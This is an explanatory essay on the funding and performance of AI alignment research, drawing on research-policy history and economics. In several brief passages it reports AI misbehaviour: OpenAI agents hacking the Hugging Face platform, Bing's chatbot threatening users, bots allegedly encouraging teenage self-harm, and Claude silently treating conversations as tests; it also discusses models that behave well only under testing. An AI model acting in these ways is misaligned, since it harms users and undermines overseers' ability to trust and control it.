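# Who should fund and perform alignment research: what the history of research funding shows

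## What is alignment research, and who pays for it and does it now?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to find out when they don't. Philanthropists, governments and frontier labs fund it. Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that train the most capable AI models. Researchers work on alignment at these labs and at nonprofits, universities and government institutes. Who should fund the research and who should do it are separate questions, and other fields of science have had to answer both.

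*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, defines the task of alignment research as making and running AI systems that do what people intend, cause no damage and stay under human control. AI safety is a wider term. It also covers, for instance, stopping criminals from using a model to build a weapon, even though a model that helps them may be doing what its user intends. Nearly all published funding totals are for safety, so they include work other than alignment.

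### What the work looks like

Training a model on human preferences is the most familiar example. A developer starts with a language model that has learned to continue text and has it write two answers to the same prompt. A person picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

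P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean a rater is equally likely to prefer either answer, and a two-point lead means about an 88% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring one. The developer then adjusts the language model towards answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Without the penalty, training tends to produce answers that the reward model rates highly but no person would like. A deeper weakness is that the method teaches a model to produce what people approve of, and people approve of some wrong answers, especially in work they cannot check.

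Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. A model processes a sentence by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, whose meanings nobody designed. A researcher might record the activations for many texts and look for a pattern that goes with one concept, such as a statement being false. The researcher then strengthens or removes the pattern to see whether the model's output changes as predicted, because a pattern can accompany a concept without affecting the output. Much of this work requires the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which frontier labs generally do not release.

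Other researchers try to prove when a method of oversight is sound, meaning that no false claim can get through it if certain stated assumptions hold. Suppose an AI system reports the total of a ledger with a million entries, and the person checking has time to look up only one. A second system has the job of objecting. The first system must state a total for each half of the ledger, and the two must add up to its original figure. The objector picks the half it thinks is wrong, the first system splits that half the same way, and after twenty rounds a single entry remains for the person to check. If the original total was false, at least one of the two half-totals must be false too, and the same holds at every later split. An honest objector therefore always has a false claim to pursue, down to an entry the person can see is wrong.

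This assumes that the objector can find the false half. It can with a ledger, but in a long scientific argument the flaw may be somewhere neither system can locate, and much of the research is about what can still be proved in that case. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University who advises the UK AI Security Institute on its grants, argues that provable guarantees fit situations where a solution has to withstand "optimization pressure", meaning a system searching hard for a way round it.

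Preference training needs a capable model and many human judgements, interpretability needs access to a model's weights, and a proof may need only a mathematician's time. There is no obvious reason why one kind of institution should be best at all of them.

### Paying and performing

The funder of a piece of research pays for it, and the performer is the organisation whose staff do it. Often a third party chooses the projects. OpenAI, for example, put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, a pooled fund. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body, runs the selection. One of the grants went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford University, who are trying to make the outcome of AI training easier to predict.

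Most of the other combinations appear in two sources. Manifund, a grant-making platform, keeps the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking or giving money. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) is an update from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest foundation.

| Who pays | Who chooses | Who does the work | A case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | The same company | The same company | OpenAI's own safety researchers |
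| Company | The same company | Universities, nonprofits, small firms | A $5 million fund from Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers |
| Companies, governments and philanthropists | State institute | University | The Alignment Project's grant to Stanford |
| Companies, governments and philanthropists | State institute | Nonprofit | The Alignment Project's grant to LawZero, founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio |
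| Philanthropist | Foundation | Nonprofit | Coefficient Giving's support for Redwood Research, more than $70 million over two years |
| Philanthropist | Foundation | University | Schmidt Sciences' grants for AI safety research, mostly academic |
| Government | Government agencies | University | AI Forge, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation |
| Government | State institute | State institute | Research by the UK AI Security Institute's own staff |

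The top row is lab-internal research, where one company funds the research, chooses the projects and does the work. Funders can also contribute resources other than money. In October 2026, for example, the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power that it values at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

### The money in late 2026

Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2024 it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and helping new organisations start). In 2025 it committed $351 million. In September 2026 it expected to commit more than $1 billion over the year. It had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far,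 $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who helped devise the kind of two-sided checking in the ledger example.

The next largest philanthropic funders are a good deal smaller, and their figures for 2026 rest on very mixed evidence. Manifund gives these:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | none | $250m | An estimate; the foundation had published no list of these grants by 1 November |
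| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors | $60m | $200m | A target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m | A ceiling for all its focus areas together |
| Astralis Foundation, which pools money from over a dozen donors | no figure | $100m | A target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Grants it expects from its main round |
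| Lightcone Commons, a new grant round with several donors | none | $45m | The expected size of a first round, results unpublished |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | An estimate; winners not yet announced |

Including Coefficient and the smallest funders on Manifund's list, expected giving for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, up from about $570 million in 2025. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. There are also fewer independent sources of money than rows. Moskovitz put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and both he and that fund's founding donor, Jaan Tallinn, helped pay for the first round of Lightcone Commons.

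The Alignment Project is small by comparison. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million and grew to £27 million after OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined. OpenAI's share is about a fifth. The first call drew more than 800 applications, of which the UK AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

All these totals are uncertain, though double counting is probably the least important reason. Coefficient gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million in 2025, for instance, and BlueDot now makes its own grants, so some of the same dollars may appear in both funders' rows. But Manifund projects from BlueDot's running totals that BlueDot will grant only about $11 million in all of 2026, and judges that such overlaps do not change the overall picture.

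Funding commitments can be much larger than the payments made in any one year. Redwood's $70 million covers two years. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over "three to seven years", which could mean anywhere from about €7 million to €17 million a year. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to press reporting that Manifund cites. Payments are a better guide to how much research is happening this year, but most funders publish commitments.

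Funding totals also depend on which grants are counted. Coefficient's own figure for 2025 is $351 million, while Manifund got $409 million by adding up two of the foundation's public grant lists for that year. The $58 million difference is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in total that year. Neither figure isolates alignment research. Coefficient's update also highlights $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on the progress and economics of AI. That work is useful but does not itself make any model safer. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme includes work on biological threats, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people. Research like the three examples above therefore certainly receives well under the full $1.85 billion, but the published figures do not allow a good estimate of its share.

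### What the labs spend on their own work

Research inside AI labs is even harder to measure. Anthropic has applied to sell shares to the public, so US law requires it to disclose its finances. The cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) give no figure for safety or alignment research, though they describe the company's legal duty to weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of others it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue, losses and computing costs from the filing, but it gives no figure for this research either. Epoch AI sorts AI companies' spending into computing power for research and development, other computing power, staff and everything else, and safety work could fall under any of those.

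Headcounts are the nearest substitute. *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reports that roughly 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work on safety, or 3.4%. About 200 of them are at OpenAI and two or three are at xAI. The summary doesn't define a safety job, so the count may include policy staff and content moderators, and may miss engineers who do alignment work under other titles as part of ordinary model training.

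*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted about 600 people working full-time on technical safety across the field in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. Adding Olson's 373 to that total would count Google DeepMind's staff twice, since the 600 include them, though not the staff of Anthropic or OpenAI.

Some outsiders have tried counting publications. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* describes a method that collects the titles of each lab's research outputs, uses a language model to classify whether each is about safety, and estimates how the share changes over time. The method costs little to run, and anyone can repeat it. But titles don't show how much the research cost, and what a company puts on its website depends partly on what it wants people to see. The analysis includes a warning against comparing Google DeepMind's long index of papers with the blog posts that OpenAI and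 Anthropic choose to feature.

As a rough estimate, 373 people at an assumed $1 million each per year for pay and overheads would cost a little under $400 million, close to what Coefficient committed in 2025. That excludes the computing power for their experiments, which could cost more. Spending on lab-internal research is therefore probably on the same order as philanthropic spending, but the evidence would also fit a figure several times higher.

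Spending on AI itself is much larger than philanthropy for AI safety. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the whole year's expected philanthropy for AI safety, on the widest definition, would cover about seventeen days of this spending. Much of that computing serves paying customers rather than going into new models, so training costs are a stricter comparison. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, about seven times what all the funders on Manifund's list gave that year.

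### Public goods, spillovers and appropriability

Three terms from economics help explain who might be willing to pay. A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that it is hard to stop anyone from using. Street lighting is the textbook case. A published proof that an oversight method is sound comes close, because any lab in any country can use it for free without using it up.

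A spillover is the part of a benefit that goes to people who did not pay for it. If one lab develops and publishes a method for detecting models that behave well only during tests, its rivals' customers and people who never use AI are safer too.

Appropriability is how much of the benefit the payer can keep. Preference training is highly appropriable because it helped turn programs that merely continued text into assistants people pay for, and a company that does it better has a better product to sell. A method for spotting a rare but disastrous failure is less appropriable, since most of the people it protects are not customers of the company that paid for it. Low appropriability is the usual reason to expect companies to spend too little on something. However, a lab can keep a finding secret, and then it is no longer a public good, even though ten other labs could have used it at no extra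 cost.

### How to judge a funding model

A way of funding research can do well in one respect and badly in another, so it helps to set the tests in advance. One test is scale, meaning whether the arrangement can raise enough money and spend it well. A funder can have enough money and still struggle to spend it well. Coefficient Giving, for example, says its impact is limited mainly by staff time.

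Funding speed matters because the models change quickly. Coefficient took twelve days from its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for an institute he is setting up. Schmidt Sciences closed two calls for proposals in May and had named no winners from either by 1 November.

Access means the models and computing power that a project needs. Researchers can buy computing power, but to study the inside of a frontier model they generally need the lab's consent as well.

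Researchers are independent if their funding leaves them free to choose awkward questions and publish unwelcome answers. A company that employs its own safety researchers can also reorganize them. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research groups under a new vice president in July 2026. It is debatable whether this weakened the safety work or brought it closer to the models, but OpenAI alone made the decision. Outside researchers have more freedom. For example, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face over several days. Some funders also protect their own independence, such as Astralis, which takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

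A variety of approaches is worth funding as long as nobody knows which will work. The Alignment Project's 60 grants range from learning theory to economics and cognitive science. The number of people deciding what to fund also matters, because a field that gets more than half of its philanthropic money from one foundation is exposed to that foundation's mistakes.

Funders also differ in accountability, meaning who has to explain the results and to whom. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company's prospectus describes AI's risks to its shareholders at length but does not count the harm its products could do to everyone else. Foundations answer to even fewer people than companies do. Coefficient sped up its grants partly by cutting approvals, so a typical grant now needs the active consent of only one person besides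 the staff member who investigated it. This also leaves one fewer point at which someone could object.

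## Is alignment research basic science, applied work or both?

Basic research seeks fundamental understanding, and applied research seeks to solve a particular practical problem. Since the 1940s governments have used this distinction to decide what to fund and how closely to direct it. If alignment research is basic science, the usual advice is to give good researchers steady money and let them choose their own questions, whereas if it is applied work, funders are usually advised to set a goal and pay whoever can reach it.

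### Bush's case for free inquiry

The argument for leaving researchers free comes mostly from Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the American government's civilian research effort in the Second World War. In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked Bush how the country should support science in peacetime. Mazuzan recounts in *The National Science Foundation* (1994) that Bush had manoeuvred to get the request, partly to counter a rival plan in the Senate.

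In *Science the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) argued that new drugs, weapons and products depend on general knowledge of nature, which comes from research "performed without thought of practical ends". He called this knowledge "scientific capital", a fund that practical work draws on. His best evidence came from the Second World War. The US Army's death rate from disease had fallen from 14.1 per thousand in the First World War to 0.6 in the Second, and Bush attributed this to a backlog of basic findings from before the war. Many of the scientists who led the development of radar had previously studied the atomic nucleus.

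He also thought that some basic research was certain to prove useful but that nobody could predict which investigations would. Many important discoveries had come from experiments with quite different aims. A funder who supports only work with an obvious use will therefore miss some of the most useful results.

Bush wanted universities and independent institutes to do this work, because companies face constant commercial pressure. But spending on it was growing more slowly than spending on applying existing knowledge. Between 1930 and 1940, industry and government, which mostly funded applied research, more than doubled their research spending, from $140 million to $309 million. Universities increased theirs by only about half, from $20 million to $31 million, and the institutes' spending fell.

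His solution was a new federal agency with stable funding and no laboratories of its own. The government would pay universities to do the research, and scientists would decide what was worth studying.

### Kilgore's rival plan

Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, had been working on the question since 1942. He wanted the public, through its politicians, to choose the purposes that research served. Kevles's examples in *Changed Partnership* are help for small businesses, pollution control and cheap electricity for rural areas. Kilgore's agency would pay for applied as well as basic research, support the social sciences and spread at least part of its money around the country. Bush wanted the money to go to the best scientists, wherever they were. The two camps also disagreed about who should own patents on publicly funded inventions.

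In July 1945 Bush arranged for another senator, Warren Magnuson, to introduce a bill based on his report. Kilgore had not been consulted and reportedly felt "double-crossed" (Blevins 2020, *NSF and postwar US science*). He introduced a competing bill the following Monday, and the argument went on for nearly five years.

The hardest question was who would control the agency. Bush wanted a part-time board dominated by scientists to appoint the director, because he feared that politicians would otherwise steer the research. Congress passed a bill along these lines in 1947, but President Truman vetoed it. He wrote that the agency would be "divorced from control by the people" and that this showed "a distinct lack of faith in democratic processes".

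The law that created the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950 was a compromise. The president appoints both the director and a board of 24 part-time members. The act required the agency to avoid "undue concentration" of its money but let its leaders decide what that meant. In practice, NSF staff sent each proposal to outside scientists for review and chose mainly on scientific merit. Truman got a director who answered to him, and Bush's side got most of what it wanted in how projects were chosen.

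The delay weakened Bush's plan. By 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the National Institutes of Health and the Office of Naval Research had each taken over part of the work he had planned for one agency. He had asked for $33.5 million in the first year, but the NSF's first real research budget, for the financial year 1952, was $3.5 million. By then, Mazuzan writes, agencies with practical missions were paying for the great bulk of basic research. So the United States never had a system in which one agency funded pure science and others applied it.

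### The linear model

Many policymakers nonetheless took from Bush a simple model of how science becomes useful, now called the linear model of innovation. In this model, basic research produces a discovery, applied research finds a use for it, development turns that into a working product, and a company makes and sells it. If the model is right, a government that wants more products in thirty years should spend more on basic research now.

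One objection to the linear model is that technology can also lead to basic science. Steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for a century before Sadi Carnot worked out, in 1824, how much work any engine could get from a given amount of heat. Thermodynamics grew out of that question. Another objection is that engineers often improve a product for decades using science that is already in textbooks, and learn what else they need by building and testing. The model also assumes that a scientist is either seeking understanding or solving a problem, but not both.

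Historians have examined at length whether Bush believed in the linear model, as Backhouse and Maas note. His report supports both readings. He called basic research the "pacemaker of technological progress", which suggests a linear view. But he also credited a government-coordinated programme of research and development with getting penicillin to the troops, and he wrote that much of the work in government agencies falls somewhere between basic and applied. Such work has a practical purpose but still involves long investigation of fundamental questions.

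### Two attempts to test it

In the 1960s the Defense Department was spending heavily on research and wanted to know what it was getting. To find out, it ran Project Hindsight, which Colonel Raymond Isenson of the US Army directed. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering published the final account as *Project Hindsight* (1969).

Isenson's teams of scientists and engineers studied 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes and a transport aircraft. They looked in each for science or technology that its predecessor had lacked, then traced each idea back through interviews, starting with the designers, until they reached the person who first had it. They called each new idea, together with the work that first tested it, an "event". The teams had about three months for each system and documented 710 events, all from 1945 or later.

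Most of these events came from people working on a known problem. In 61% of cases the researchers were trying to meet a specific system's needs, and more than 85% of the technological events happened after a group working on applications had defined the problem. For the Minuteman II missile, about 60% of the events took place after development had begun. Basic research commissioned to solve a particular problem was used in a weapon about nine years after it was conceived, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. An early draft concluded that recent undirected research had contributed very little, which alarmed the agencies that funded such research.

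*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), a study commissioned by the National Science Foundation, traced the origins of five innovations and found that each began with "nonmission" research, done without special regard for its use.

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who paid | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| What it traced | 20 military systems, compared where possible with their predecessors | Magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a chemical technique) |
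| How far back | 1945 | No limit; the earliest events date from the 1850s |
| Result | Most useful work aimed at a defined need | About 70% of events were nonmission research, peaking 20 to 30 years before the innovation |

The difference in time windows explains part of the disagreement. TRACES starts its history of ferrites with crystal chemistry in 1895, which Hindsight's cut-off would have excluded. Across the five TRACES cases, 70% of the nonmission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Suppose there were 100 events, 70 of them nonmission. A 20-year window would include 21 of those 70, and about 19 of the other 30 if they were spread over time like the mission-oriented ones. The nonmission share would then drop from 70% to about half.

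Half is still far more than "very little", so something else must explain the rest of the gap. Much of it probably comes from the choice of cases. Hindsight mostly compared a weapon with its previous version, which left out any science that both versions relied on. TRACES studied new kinds of products and stopped at their first appearance, before the years of engineering improvement that Hindsight was designed to detect. A longer window might not have changed Hindsight's result much anyway, because its events became less frequent towards the 1945 limit.

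The two studies also classified research differently. If a physicist studied a material because a missile designer needed to understand it, Hindsight called the work directed basic research. In TRACES, a separate team classified the events for each innovation, and it could have called similar work nonmission research if the physicist seemed to be motivated mainly by curiosity. Each study favoured the kind of research its sponsor funded, which is hard to dismiss as coincidence when the classifications left so much room for judgement.

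Neither study can show what would have happened if the money had been spent elsewhere. Both started with successes and worked backwards, and both counted a small improvement and a major discovery as one event each. Isenson himself warned against using his figures to value scientific knowledge as a whole. He pointed out that someone looking for a more rugged amplifier was unlikely to invent the transistor without knowing the physics of electrons in solids.

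His most interesting finding fits neither side's account. Four bodies of scientific work mattered to many of the weapons: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors. Most of that research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what was holding designers back.

### Stokes's two questions

The political scientist Donald Stokes proposed describing such work with two separate questions instead of a single line from basic to applied. In *Completing the Bush Model*, he traces the difficulty of describing it to a belief that people took from Bush's report, that seeking understanding conflicts with seeking a use. If that were true, a single line would be enough. Stokes's questions are whether the research seeks fundamental understanding and whether considerations of use guide it. The yes-or-no answers give four quadrants, three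 of which he named after a scientist or inventor.

| | Use does not guide it | Use guides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Bohr: pure basic research | Pasteur: use-inspired basic research |
| **Does not** | Unnamed | Edison: pure applied research |

Niels Bohr wanted to know how atoms are built and had no product in mind. Thomas Edison wanted electric lighting that would sell. In the 1880s he noticed a current crossing the empty space inside a bulb and patented a device that used it, without investigating the cause. Later physicists explained the effect, which became the basis of the radio valve. Louis Pasteur studied fermentation partly because a manufacturer's beet alcohol kept going bad, and he ended up showing that microbes cause both spoilage and disease. He wanted both an explanation and a remedy, and work on each helped with the other. The unnamed quadrant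 holds work such as careful bird records, which someone may keep out of interest in the particular facts.

### Where alignment agendas fall

Preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, is mostly Edison's kind of work. Its developers wanted a model that did as people asked, and they judged the method by whether it did. They did not need a theory of what was happening inside the network. They borrowed the formula that turns scores into probabilities from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. Calling preference training Edison's kind of work can be disputed, because some researchers who study it do work closer to Pasteur's. They measure how far a reward model's scores drift from people's real preferences as training goes on, and they are looking for a general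 law that would hold for models nobody has trained yet.

Interpretability is the clearest case of use-inspired basic research. Someone who finds the internal pattern that goes with false statements has learned something general about how networks represent ideas, and may also have the beginnings of a lie detector. Researchers disagree about how much explanation they need. A monitor can be useful even if nobody knows why it works, but the more a group settles for such tools, the closer it moves to Edison's purely applied research. Anthropic's interpretability team announced in a December 2026 update by Jack Lindsey that it was shifting its focus from fully explaining networks towards safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months.

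Learning theory is the study of what a system will learn from given data, and why. It matters for alignment because good behaviour in training is only evidence about behaviour afterwards, and a theory could show how strong that evidence is. The Alignment Project funds work of this kind by Silverstein and Ganguli at Stanford. But many people in the field would be studying the same questions even if nobody worried about AI. Because Stokes's questions are about motives, the same theorem can be Bohr's kind of work to the mathematician who proved it and Pasteur's kind to the funder who paid for it.

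Debate, the two-sided oversight method from the ledger example, grew out of pure theory. In the 1980s, computer scientists began asking how a weak checker could test the claims of a much more powerful, untrusted party. They did not have language models in mind. Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, and two colleagues applied this reasoning to AI oversight in 2018, about thirty years later, a gap much like those in TRACES. Proving new theorems about debate now belongs with Pasteur, because the purpose is practical and the results are general. Testing whether human judges pick the honest side is closer to Edison.

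Agent foundations is the hardest area to classify. It uses mathematics to study what an ideal reasoner would do, for instance when it must predict a world that contains itself, or when it can rewrite its own goals. Its supporters class it with Pasteur's work because they think nobody can reliably build a safe agent without knowing what an agent is, just as nobody could plan a moon landing without a theory of gravity. Sceptics reply that the idealised agents have little in common with trained neural networks, so the work belongs with Bohr's, even though it is presented as practical. Both sides agree that the motive is practical, but they disagree about whether the results will ever apply to real systems, which Stokes's questions don't cover.

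The scheme's reliance on stated motives is a weakness for funders. A researcher can easily change the stated motive for a project, and has good reason to do so when a funder is paying for usefulness. Funders would learn more by asking what result would change how someone trains or tests a model, and how long that result is likely to take.

### What the classification settles

The quadrants do help funders set the terms of support. Work in learning theory, agent foundations and the theory of debate may go for years without a usable result, and nobody can predict which line will succeed, so grants of a year or two with a deliverable at the end suit it badly. Work on preference training can run on shorter grants, since researchers can soon test whether a change helped. Bush thought that when one body mixes pure and applied research, the applied work drives out the pure. If Bush was right, a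 funder that wants theory should give it a separate budget.

Interpretability probably needs a mixture of basic and applied work. In Project Hindsight's four bodies of science, researchers did well when they were not tied to any one product but were in close touch with the people who had the problem. Ten years of funding would give an interpretability group that freedom, but the group would also need contact with people who train models.

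Whether research is basic or applied doesn't determine who should pay for it, because a funder with a practical mission can choose to support basic research like Bohr's. After the Second World War the Office of Naval Research, a branch of the military, paid universities for a wide range of basic research that had little to do with ships. It let scientists publish the work openly and had eminent scientists help judge the projects. The NSF later copied many of its methods.

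Some applied work should not be left to companies. Bush himself listed practical fields that private money would neglect, including public health, housing and military research. In alignment, preference training and a test for a rare, disastrous failure can both be pure applied research, but they differ greatly in appropriability, meaning how much of the benefit the funder can capture. Appropriability is a better guide than the quadrant to who will pay.

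The classification also leaves open who should do the work. Isenson compared universities, companies and the military's own laboratories and found that none was significantly more efficient than the others at producing research that people later used. Universities that made valuable scientific contributions usually had technology research going on nearby, as at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's instrumentation laboratory. He also looked at a sample of important contributions from outside the circle of recognised experts. The successful researchers had disagreed with their peers, moved away and found new funding, and he concluded that every field needs several sources of money. This matters for a field with one dominant foundation, whichever quadrant its research falls in.

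### Is there time for basic research?

Some researchers expect AI that can outperform human scientists within two or three years. If they are right, theoretical research may take too long to help. In the past, even commissioned basic research took about nine years to be used in a weapon, and undirected research often took more than twenty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that started much of the agent foundations work, turned mainly to policy and public communication in 2024 because it no longer expected technical research to succeed in time.

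Simple arithmetic supports this objection. A ten-year project helps only if ten years are available. If the chance of that is one in five, the project's benefit must be five times as large for it to be as good a bet as a quick project with the same cost and odds of success.

People who favour basic research can reply that the quick methods may fail when they matter most. Preference training is weakest on work that people cannot check, and hiring more raters does not fix that. People who favour quick, practical research can answer that each new model shows some of the next one's problems early, so they can fix things as they go. This plan is reasonable for failures that show up in testing, but much weaker against a model that behaves well only when it is being tested, because the test results are then misleading. If that kind of failure is likely, it is not unreasonable to hope that a theory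 that could rule it out would bring five times the benefit.

The old time lags may also be a poor guide to alignment research. They include years when a finding went unused because nobody needed it yet, whereas people are already waiting for alignment results. AI systems can now prove hard theorems in days, which should speed up the mathematical agendas in particular. Checking whether a theorem's assumptions hold for a real model will probably speed up less.

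Bush's own examples suggest that when time is short, it is better to apply existing knowledge than to wait for new basic science. The wartime programmes recruited people to apply what they already knew to an urgent problem, as when nuclear physicists moved to radar. Debate similarly drew on theory that was decades old. Short timelines are therefore a strong argument against founding a new field and hoping it matures by 2040, but a much weaker one against paying mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists to apply what they already know to alignment now.

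## Would AI companies do enough of it on their own?

Frontier labs already do a good deal of alignment research and could afford much more. Economists have debated since the late 1950s whether companies will do enough research when nobody else pays for it. Much of that debate goes back to a paper by Richard Nelson and another by Kenneth Arrow.

### Why companies underinvest in research

A company weighs the cost of a study against the profit it expects from the results, while society should weigh that cost against the benefit to everyone. Nelson argued in 1959 that the gap between the company's profit and the total benefit is widest in basic research, because nobody can tell in advance what a basic finding will be good for, and it often turns out to be useful in some other company's business. Companies did some basic research anyway, and Nelson concluded from this that the country should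 probably fund more of it. If a study is profitable for a company that keeps only a small part of the benefit, the whole benefit must be very large.

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) examines why competitive markets have trouble producing knowledge, as opposed to ordinary goods. One problem is risk. Nobody can predict what a study will find, and a company can't insure it against failure because insured researchers would have less reason to succeed. A large company can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow thought this an imperfect solution.

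Knowledge is also hard to sell. Buyers can't tell what a finding is worth without seeing it, and once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. Patents only partly help, since using an idea tends to reveal it, and employees take what they know with them when they change jobs.

Sharing a finding also often costs close to nothing, and producing it costs the same whether one lab uses it or fifty do. Once the finding exists, society benefits most if it is free, but a company that gives it away never gets its money back. If the company charges for the finding or keeps it secret, it recovers more of the cost, but other people go without. Arrow expected these problems to be worst in basic research, whose results are useful mainly for doing more research.

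Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body that does not have to make a profit, should finance research, but not necessarily carry it out. He also saw no need for the company to be the basic unit of research. He suggested institutes financed by industry, government and philanthropists, and contracts with individuals, who could rent their equipment.

Almost fifty years later, in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of what he had written. But he had come to dislike treating universities and public laboratories merely as remedies for market failure. Showing that companies do too little of something doesn't show that a university would do it well. He also thought both papers had treated research too much like a lottery with known odds. Often nobody imagines the path a technology ends up taking, which is a reason to have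 many groups trying different things.

### A study that nobody pays for

Suppose a study of how models conceal their aims would cost $10 million. The results would be worth $4 million to each of five AI companies and $60 million to the public. The total, $80 million, is eight times the cost, but any company that funded the whole study itself would lose $6 million.

The five could share the cost. Each would pay $2 million and come out $2 million ahead. However, a company that stays out of the pool can still read the published results:

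| Companies in the pool | Each one pays | Each one gains, after paying | A company outside gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | $2m | $2m | – |
| 4 | $2.5m | $1.5m | $4m |
| 3 | $3.3m | $0.7m | $4m |
| 2 | $5m | loses $1m | $4m, if the study goes ahead |
| 1 | $10m | loses $6m | $4m, if the study goes ahead |

A company that leaves the pool of five doubles its gain, provided the other four carry on. It has even more reason to leave a pool of four. No company would leave a pool of three, because the remaining two would lose money and drop the study. A pool of three could therefore last, but every company would rather be one of the two outside it, and the study may never start while they all wait for others to commit. A contract that takes effect only if all five sign would solve this, because no company could then leave without stopping the study.

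Even under that contract, the companies would consider only their own $20 million gain. If the study cost $25 million, they would not pool their money to fund it, even though doing it would leave the world $55 million better off. Companies can deal with the spillovers among themselves by cooperating, but somebody else has to pay for the benefit to the public.

One company might instead pay the whole $10 million and sell the results to the other four for $3 million each, which would leave it $6 million ahead. But the other four would have to agree on a price for results they had not seen.

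Whether companies would fund the study depends heavily on how its benefit is divided. If one company stood to gain $12 million, it would pay for the study by itself, and everyone else would benefit for free. The case for leaving alignment research to the labs is that much of it would benefit a single company enough for that company to fund it alone.

### The case for the labs

Some alignment research helps sell products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of preference training, began as a safety technique. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives it as an example of safety work that also makes a model more useful.

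Failures can also hurt the companies themselves. Microsoft's reputation suffered when its Bing chatbot started threatening users shortly after its launch in 2023. The chatbot company Character.ai has faced lawsuits alleging that its bots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) describes this and other cases. A company that expects to be sued or regulated has a selfish reason to find out how its models go wrong.

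The people who build a model are likely to see its problems first. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that gradually releasing more capable systems reveals problems early, and that much alignment work has to be closely tied to building and deploying models. Labs also have better access to frontier models and computing power than outsiders do.

For example, Anthropic used a tool that translates Claude's internal activations into text when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the tool, which consists of two language models. One writes a description of the activations, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations match the originals, so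 the description has to contain information about them. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude was treating a conversation as a test without saying so, which Anthropic needed to know before releasing the model. Anthropic also published the training code, so outsiders got some of the benefit.

All this is convincing for problems that would soon hurt the company, but much less so for rare catastrophes. A company can lose no more than everything it owns, so if a disaster did a hundred times that much damage, other people would bear 99% of the harm. The founders and staff may care about that harm anyway. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI all began partly out of concern about large-scale risks from AI, but add that rising financial stakes may make the companies more driven by profit.

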